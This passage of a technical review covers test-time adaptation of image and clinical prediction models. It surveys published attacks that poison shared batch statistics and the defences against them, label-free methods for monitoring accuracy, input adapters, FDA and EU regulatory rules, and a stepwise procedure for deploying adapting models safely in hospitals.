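One defence mixes the stored source statistics into the batch statistics and uses only the source statistics in some of the last layers. It reduced the attack's success rate by about 50% on an ordinary network and lowered accuracy only slightly, but an attacker with more malicious images could still succeed.

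### An attacker who sees less

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such strong assumptions can exaggerate the danger. An online service does not normally show one customer another's images, or reveal weights that change with every batch. The attacker they consider knows only the starting model, which may be a public download, and the model's answers to the attacker's own inputs. This attacker must also send malicious inputs during adaptation, between other users' inputs, whereas in TePA, an earlier attack, the attacker could send them all before adaptation began.

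Under these rules, the attack by Wu and colleagues was much weaker. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised Tent's error on other users' images from 19.7% to 26.0%, and raised the error of six other methods by at most 1.4 points. But Su and colleagues also designed two new attacks for this setting, which raised the error of some methods much more. The next table compares error without an attack and under the strongest attack they tried. ROID is a method that keeps mixing the source weights back into the model.

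| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 46.2% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7% → 73.9% | 60.3% → 92.1% | 63.5% → 78.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% → 45.2% | 32.2% → 47.3% | – |
| TTAC | 17.4% → 34.0% | 31.9% → 40.7% | – |
| SAR | 18.9% → 26.8% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% → 18.3% | 32.1% → 32.8% | 63.0% → 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% → 19.1% | 29.1% → 32.3% | 53.4% → 59.9% |

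CoTTA and ROID were the most robust. On ImageNet-C, all four methods still made fewer errors under attack than the unadapted model. These figures are average error rates, so they can't be compared directly with success rates for attacks on a single chosen image.

A later study, *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), found that targeted attacks are possible even when the attacker knows the starting model but not the adaptation method or other users' inputs. The attacker tries to make the model misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen marker, such as a small patch on a photographed object. Across three benchmarks, five methods and two kinds of marker, the attack succeeded on 67 to 97% of marked inputs. The overall mix of predicted classes hardly changed, so a check on class frequencies could miss the attack. However, the attack requires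 both a marker on the victim's input and malicious images in the same batch.

An attacker can also do harm without knowing anything about the model or altering any images. In *R.I.P*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) simulated an attacker who keeps resubmitting images that the model has misclassified. A user could do the same by accident, for example by resubmitting a scan after a strange result. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error over 500 batches rose from 33.9% to 47.0% for PeTTA and from 31.1% to 34.2% for CoTTA. The attacker needs some labelled images and has to fill the input stream for a long time.

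The two studies' results differ on methods that train on altered copies of an input. Hoang and colleagues found these methods the most vulnerable, because each copy of a misclassified image spreads the wrong label to more of the embedding space. Su and colleagues found altered copies to be a very effective defence, because the alterations disrupt an attacker's carefully chosen pixel changes. The same design can therefore help against manipulated images but do harm when the images are genuine. CoTTA was among the most resilient methods in both studies.

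### Replacing the mean with the median

MedBN (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known defence against attacks through batch statistics. It replaces ordinary batch normalisation, subtracting each channel's batch median instead of its mean.

Suppose five inputs have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one channel. The mean and the median are both 3. If an attacker controls the last input and changes its value to 100, the mean jumps to 22 but the median stays at 3. If the attacker chooses −100 instead, the mean falls to −18 but the median falls only to 2. However extreme this one value is, the median stays between 2 and 3. If the attacker controls the last two inputs, the median stays between 1 and 3. An attacker who controls three inputs has a majority and can set the median to any value.

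MedBN protects the centre, but an extreme input can still distort the spread, because MedBN computes it by averaging squared distances from the median. In the example with 100, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 43. After normalisation, the other four values are still centred near zero but are almost identical. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave strong protection but substantially reduced accuracy.

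They tested MedBN against an attacker who knows the model, the defence and even the labels of the other images. The figures below are for a method that only refreshes the normalisation statistics, first with the mean and then with the median:

| Benchmark | Malicious images | Success against one image | Error, attack on all images | Error, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 83.9% → 19.2% | 31.0% → 22.3% | 14.9% → 15.2% |
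| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 91.8% → 2.8% | 59.8% → 48.6% | 40.1% → 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 97.8% → 0.4% | 81.5% → 69.7% | 66.6% → 69.6% |

On ImageNet-C, the attacks had almost no effect on MedBN, but MedBN raised error by 2.9 points when there was no attack. Its protection weakened as the share of malicious images grew. On CIFAR-10-C, when 40% of the batch was malicious, the attack on a single image succeeded in 38.3% of trials with MedBN, compared with 99.5% with the mean.

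Nguyen and Nguyen later reported an attack success rate of about 80% against MedBN. They argue that the median makes it hard to optimise malicious images against the protected model, but that images designed for the original model still work. If so, the tests by Park and colleagues may have made MedBN look safer than it is.

A median also gives little weight to an honest minority, such as patients from a ward with a different sensor.

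### Other defences

Many adaptation methods already skip inputs with uncertain predictions, but this gives little protection against an attacker whose inputs produce confident predictions. Park and colleagues started with batches in which 20% of the images were malicious. After entropy or confidence filters removed some of the images, at least 15% of the rest were still malicious.

Su and colleagues added defences one at a time to a simple method that minimises entropy. They measured its error on CIFAR-10-C under their two attacks:

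| Defences | Confident malicious inputs | Uncertain malicious inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Filter and altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Filter, altered copies and averaged weights | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The full combination brought error close to 19.7%, Tent's error without an attack. But Su and colleagues did not design their attacks to defeat this combination. Nguyen and Nguyen found that CoTTA's averaged weights initially cut their attack's success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the malicious images raised it to 41%. Rifat (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, reports an attack that needs no labels and describes existing defences as almost ineffective.

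SAFER, a defence that Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, propose, makes four altered copies of every input. It drops whichever of the five versions agrees least with the others, then averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree. The adaptation method learns from this average. The table gives Tent's accuracy on PACS, with malicious images prepared on a separate model:

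| Defence | No malicious images | Half malicious | All malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Plain average of the five versions | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Simple image compression provided most of the benefit. These scores also include the malicious images, so they don't isolate the harm to other users. The unadapted network's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 37.6% when all images were malicious, although one input cannot affect its prediction on another. Tent with MedBN reached only 25.0% accuracy in that test, but a median offers no protection when the whole batch is malicious. Koziak and Guo also found that SAFER's protection collapsed when the attacker designed images to defeat it.

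*PTTA* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) mixes harmful inputs with benign ones instead of discarding them, which avoids the need for a carefully tuned filter. The paper uses "malicious" for any input that harms adaptation, whether or not an attacker sent it. *R-TPT* (2025) uses prompt tuning to protect CLIP's answers to manipulated images, but does not address harm to other users.

### How exposed are prototype methods?

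None of these studies reports an attack on T3A, TDA or PTA, so part of this comparison is reasoning from how the methods work:

| Type of method | What one user's input can change for others | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after every input, no shared batch statistics (AdaTTT, MEMO) | Nothing | Design |
| Frozen encoder, fixed prototypes | Nothing | Design |
| Fixed source prototypes, adapted encoder (TTAC, Choi and colleagues) | Encoder | Tests on TTAC |
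| Frozen encoder, pseudo-prototypes or cache (T3A, TDA, PTA) | Prototypes | Reasoning |
| Adapted encoder and pseudo-prototypes (BP-TTA) | Both | Reasoning |

Resetting the model after every input gives the clearest protection because each prediction is then independent of other inputs. Wu and colleagues left such methods out of their tests for this reason. An attacker can still fool the model about the attacker's own input. Fixed prototypes with a frozen encoder also keep predictions independent, provided that the data used to compute the prototypes contained no malicious inputs.

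Fixed source prototypes offer only partial protection when the encoder adapts. An attacker can't move the prototypes but can change where the encoder places other users' inputs. Of the methods Su and colleagues tested, the closest to this setup is TTAC, which matches local clusters to stored source statistics. Its error on CIFAR-10-C nearly doubled when the model's predictions on the malicious inputs were confident but wrong, and rose by only 1.3 points when those predictions were uncertain. Hoang and colleagues added a loss based on source prototypes to a simple adaptation method, which reduced but did not eliminate the harm from resubmitted images.

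T3A's frozen encoder prevents that kind of damage, but its prototypes can still move. In the earlier worked example, three inputs moved the decision boundary enough to change the predicted class of a fourth. If one user had sent those three inputs and another had sent the fourth, the first user would have changed the second user's result.

The size of T3A's support sets affects the risk. Every stored embedding has length 1, so replacing one of M members moves the average by at most 2/M, or 0.1 when M is 20. But an attacker who sends 20 inputs with lower entropy than everyone else's could fill the set, and those inputs would stay there until even more confident ones arrived. Without a limit on M, legitimate inputs would gradually dilute the attacker's. TDA's positive cache has the same weakness as a small support set, although CLIP's original scores still contribute to its predictions.

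PTA's running prototypes are easier to move, but they also recover. Under its update formula, 14 malicious images in a row, each assigned to a class with probability 1, would supply about half of that class's prototype. Benign images classified with the same confidence would then reduce this influence at the same rate. PTA performed well when Huang and colleagues started the stream with images that CLIP naturally misclassified, but an attacker could choose more harmful images.

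Medians could also protect prototypes, since Park and colleagues show that their argument extends from single numbers to vectors. A median would help only while malicious inputs make up less than half of a class's stored members, so it would fail against an attacker who can fill a small cache.

When sites share what their models have learned, an attacker at one site can also affect models at the others. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes an attack on models that adapt at several sites and share updates. In Latte, a malicious clinic could upload a false prototype for other clinics to borrow. Latte weights prototypes by similarity, which would block crude attempts but not a false prototype close to the images the attacker wants misclassified.

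## What should be checked before a deployed model is allowed to adapt?

Without local labels, an operator has to rely on indirect signs that adaptation is doing harm. One is instability, where small random changes to the model change many of its answers.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, measure this instability with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. For each batch, AETTA works as follows:

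1. Classify the inputs with the adapted model.
2. Classify them again with ten copies, each with different parts switched off.
3. Compute D, the average share of the copies' answers that differ from the model's own.
4. Average the copies' class probabilities over the whole batch, and compute the entropy H̄ of that average.
5. Estimate the error rate as D · (H̄/H_max)⁻³, where H_max is the highest possible entropy.

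The last step is needed because copies of a collapsed model agree even when they are wrong. If the copies disagree on only 5% of inputs but H̄ is half its maximum, the estimated error is 40%.

In theory, expected disagreement equals expected error under two conditions. The model and its copies must behave like independent results of the same training procedure. Their combined predictions must also be calibrated, so that a class chosen by 70% of such models is right 70% of the time. Failed adaptation breaks the second condition. The correction in step 5 is practical but leaves out an unknown term, so the error of AETTA's estimate has no guaranteed bound.

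Lee and colleagues tested AETTA with six adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. On average, its accuracy estimate for a batch was off by 5 to 10 percentage points, while the model's own confidence was off by 6 to 41 points. AETTA can therefore reveal a collapse, but it can't show whether a method such as T3A has gained its usual one or two points.

The correction also treats uneven predictions as a sign of failure. Suppose a ventilation model correctly predicts an average risk of 5% for its patients. H̄ is then 29% of its maximum, and the correction turns a 1% disagreement into an estimated error of 43%.

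AETTA can also trigger resets when its last five accuracy estimates fall below the five before them, or when an estimate drops below a floor such as 20%. The resets raised accuracy by 36.8 points for Tent and 48.6 for EATA, which had both been failing, but lowered it by 5 to 6 points for three methods that were more stable.

### An alarm for rising error

An operator may only need to know whether error has passed a limit. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) track the average error since deployment. They raise an alarm when a lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the source error by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 points.

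To do this without labels, they use the model's uncertainty, u, which is 1 minus its highest class probability. They flag every input whose u exceeds a threshold. The bound is then

local error ≥ share of local inputs flagged − share of source inputs flagged although the model was right.

Suppose a model has 10% error on source data, and the monitor flags 5% of source inputs even though the model gets them right. If the monitor then flags 40% of local inputs, local error is at least 35% (40% minus 5%) before allowing for chance, far above the 15% limit. Adaptation can make all predictions more confident, so the monitor resets its threshold after each update using 1,000 labelled source examples, though 100 worked almost as well.

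The guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the model runs. In the experiments, this limit was 20%. The guarantee does not limit the probability of missing a harmful change. It also assumes that the local rate of false flags (correct predictions that are flagged) exceeds the rate on source data by no more than the local rate of unflagged errors. Checking this requires local labels.

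Schirmer and colleagues tested Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. Under severe noise on ImageNet-C, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for every method. It did not sound on ordinary ImageNet photographs, or on satellite images where error rose slowly but stayed below the limit. It also detected a collapse they induced by setting Tent's learning rate very high. For T3A, uncertainty was a poor signal and the alarm failed under severe shifts. The distance from an embedding to its nearest prototype gave a tighter bound.

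A monitor that averages error over the whole deployment is slow to detect a late failure. If a model has 10% error on its first 10,000 inputs and 50% after that, the average takes about 1,430 more inputs to reach 15%, even with no margin for chance. If the error stays at 10% for the first 100,000 inputs instead, the delay is ten times as long. Restarting the monitor regularly shortens the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

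### Betting that the inputs have changed

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) presents POEM, a method that combines a test for shift with adaptation. POEM first stores the prediction entropies of unlabelled source examples. For each new input, it then computes u, the share of stored entropies that are no higher than the input's own prediction entropy. Without a shift, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

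POEM then places an imaginary bet that u will be above or below 0.5. It starts with a wealth of S = 1 and updates it by

S ← S · (1 + ε(u − 0.5)),

where ε sets the direction and size of the bet and depends only on earlier inputs. If there is no shift, the bets are fair, and the probability that S ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm at S = 100 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 1%. With ε = 1, fourteen inputs in a row with u = 0.9 would set it off.

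This alarm does not switch adaptation on. Instead, the size of the bet determines how far POEM tries to move each entropy. Its target is the source entropy at rank

Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u.

When ε is 0, Q(u) equals u and the model does not change. When ε is 1, an input at u = 0.9 gets a target of 0.855, and a gradient step on the normalisation layers makes the model's prediction for that input slightly more confident.

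On ImageNet-C, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, while EATA reached 64.1%. With a ResNet-50, POEM beat EATA by only 0.3 points. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, POEM kept accuracy about the same and changed calibration and weights less than the other methods did.

The test detects shifts whether or not they do harm. Under the mildest change in brightness, the wealth of an unadapted model rose as high as 10²⁰⁰. Bar and colleagues warn that a change in class frequencies alone could cause needless adaptation. The test can also miss a shift that leaves the average of u at 0.5, for example by making some predictions more certain and others less certain.

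Adaptation also makes a shift harder to detect, because POEM changes the model until its entropies look like those on source data. The model's answers can still be wrong when its entropies look normal. An operator should therefore run the same test on a frozen copy of the model, where the shift can still be detected.

### When the relation between input and label changes

None of these three methods can detect concept shift by itself, because their statistics depend only on the inputs, the model and stored source data. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients on high-flow oxygen a 90% chance of needing a ventilator the next day. At the source hospital 90 of them do, but at a hospital that intubates later only 30 do. The model's error on these patients rises from 10% to 70%, while entropy, dropout disagreement and wealth stay the same.

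Only outcomes can reveal the problem in this example. The risk monitor's assumption would still hold, since unflagged errors only make it easier to satisfy. The monitor's bound would remain true but be too low to raise an alarm. POEM and AETTA explicitly assume that the relation between input and label stays the same.

### Correcting the input to a frozen model

If a hospital has labels, it can use them without changing the model. *Adapt the Data, Not the Model* (Gotfrid, Aran and colleagues, 2026) places a small trainable network, InputAdapter, in front of a frozen predictor to rewrite each patient's measurements so that they suit the predictor. During training, the gradient of the prediction loss passes through the predictor, but only the adapter's weights change. The adapter can also look up similar source records for context at every time step.

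They trained predictors on MIMIC-IV and moved them to two other intensive-care databases, eICU and HiRID. Without adaptation, AUC fell by 4.1 to 14.5 points. These are the results on eICU:

| Task | Frozen model | Best existing method | InputAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, AUC | 71.6 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| Death, AUC | 80.8 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| Acute kidney injury, AUC | 85.6 | 89.5 | 90.8 |

The average error in predicting length of stay fell from 42.5 to 37.1 hours. A version that used no source records in training did about as well. An adapter trained for one type of network also helped two others, which kept 53 to 103% of the gain.

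*Adapt the Data, Not the Model* compares its method with existing ones, including T3A, Tent, SHOT, SAR and EATA. It assumes that local labels are available, but those five methods don't use them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that changing the input is better than changing the model when both have the same information.

Evidence from wearable motion sensors suggests that correcting the input can work better than updating the encoder. In *Does Source-Free Time-Series Adaptation Really Require Updating the Encoder?* (2026), learned corrections to the input's frequencies raised the average score from 60.8% to 69.9%. Updating the encoder instead gave 60.7%, and doing both gave 62.5%.

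An adapter can make a system unsafe even if the predictor is frozen, because it can remove the detail that separates two diagnoses. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) calls preserving such information the main open challenge for methods that change the input. Other designs correct a later stage. *Recurrent Domain Incremental Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) learns corrections to the embeddings from a small labelled set, then freezes those corrections. *PatientWM* (2026) adjusts only the output, using 56 parameters fitted on 328 labelled examples.

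### Rebuilding prototypes from local labels

A simpler option is to keep the encoder and replace the prototypes with averages of correctly labelled local examples. Using correct labels avoids T3A's main weakness, which is its reliance on pseudo-labels. The prototypes then stay fixed.

Kuritcyn, Kletzander and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of labelled prototypes in *Towards interactive AI-authoring with prototypical few-shot classifiers in histopathology*. They trained an encoder to recognise seven kinds of colon tissue on slides from one hospital and one scanner, with artificial colour changes. They grouped each class's labelled examples into several clusters and gave each new image the class of the nearest cluster centre.

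Accuracy was about 90% on slides from other scanners and centres, much the same as on in-house slides. Prototypes built from other scanners' images changed accuracy by an average of 1.8 points. The encoder was already robust in this case, so local prototypes had little to correct.

Labels were more useful for a new task. To find urinary tract tumours, the researchers outlined three regions for each tissue subtype and kept the encoder unchanged. The new prototypes reached 93.6% accuracy on 37 slides, compared with 59% for always answering "healthy".

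Kumar, TehraniNasab and colleagues (2026) do the same in *PIKACHU* with frozen image encoders and one prototype per class, learning only the temperature τ. With an encoder trained on medical images and text, accuracy was 69% on skin images, 72% on retinal cross-sections and 79% on diabetic eye disease. This beat zero-shot prediction, but the test covered new tasks, not new hospitals.

### How many labels match unlabelled adaptation?

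No study here gives a single number for how many correct labels per class are needed to match pseudo-labels, but in a simple model it depends on the pseudo-label error rate. The model has two classes whose averages are 2 apart, each with a spread of 1. As in the earlier analysis of wrong pseudo-labels, if a random fraction e of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the prototype is off by 2e, however many inputs arrive. A prototype from n correct labels is typically off by 1/√n. Matching a prototype built from pseudo-labels therefore takes about six correct labels per class when 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and 100 when 5% are wrong.

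Labels are therefore most useful where the model performs worst, but they are slow to collect for rare outcomes. At the ventilation study's Site B, where 5.5% of stays ended in ventilation, collecting six positive cases would take less than a month, but collecting 100 would take over a year.

Unlabelled adaptation can win when it has more to work with. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, trained two encoders to bring embeddings of each class from two hospitals together. They used labels from the source hospital and pseudo-labels from the other. For comparison, they trained a classifier on frozen embeddings with the second hospital's own labels, from a set of 300 small images. The table gives balanced accuracy:

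| Encoder and cancer | No adaptation | Unlabelled adaptation | Local labels | Adaptation, uneven classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI, lung | 78.8% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 80.5% |
| UNI, kidney | 93.3% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| CONCH, lung | 76.2% | 84.3% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| CONCH, kidney | 86.0% | 96.9% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

Adapting without labels scored higher than using local labels in three of four cases. When the local classes were split 70 to 30, it scored lower than using local labels in all four, though on different test images. The method also retrains the encoder offline with source data, which a hospital that bought its model usually can't do.

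### What medical-device rules say

In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the agency authorise specific changes in advance. Its guidance on such plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

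- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with criteria it must meet;
- an assessment of its benefits and risks.

The guidance is not binding. It allows automatic changes and changes that differ between sites or patients, but the manufacturer must be able to verify and validate them. That is difficult for a method like Tent, which updates the model after every batch and has no local labels for testing each new version.

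Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Under Article 43, changes to such a system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first conformity assessment. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Switching on adaptation in a purchased model could count as such a modification.

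These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the EU's medical-device regulation still governs changes to those devices.

Neither the FDA guidance nor the Act specifically addresses a model that adapts to one patient and then resets. A manufacturer could argue that the model keeps nothing it learns from one patient for the next, so the whole procedure is one fixed algorithm. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described an algorithm as locked if it does not change with use and always gives the same result for the same input. AdaTTT would also need fixed random numbers to meet the second condition. Regulators could still object that its weights change before each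 prediction.

Gotfrid and colleagues say that their input adapter avoids recertification because the predictor stays identical. But the adapter changes the predictions that doctors receive, so a regulator may well treat it as a change to the device.

### A procedure for deployment

1. Run the adapting model silently beside the frozen one. Give both the same patients in their real order, and keep the adapting model's output away from staff. If the method refreshes normalisation statistics, also run a version that does only that. The trial should last for several planned reset periods, since some methods improve at first and decline later.

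2. Collect a small labelled audit set. A random sample shows each model's error and calibration, including for small groups of patients. To compare the two models' accuracy, label the cases where they disagree, because the others cannot change the difference. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 1,200 patients, and the adapted model is right on 40 of those. Its gain is 1.7 points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

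3. Fix the settings. Choose the learning rate, prototype weights and filters on source data or on separate local labels, because low entropy is a poor guide. If anyone changes a setting, repeat the trial with new patients.

4. Set a reset rule. Resetting after every patient is safest, and also stops one user's inputs from affecting another's results if the model doesn't share batch statistics. If the method needs a longer memory, start with fixed intervals, as in RDumb. A reset must clear prototypes, caches and running statistics as well as weights.

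5. Set an alarm and decide who responds to it. Combine an unlabelled monitor with a regular supply of new labels, and compare the result with the frozen model's. Otherwise, an alarm can't show whether the patients or the adaptation caused the problem. Once doctors act on predictions, treatment can also change the outcomes used as labels, so record what they did after each warning.

6. Keep a way back. Store the original model and log which version made each prediction. When the alarm sounds, stop adaptation and return to the frozen model, or to care without a model if the frozen one is also failing. Practise the switch during the silent trial, when a mistake can't affect patients.
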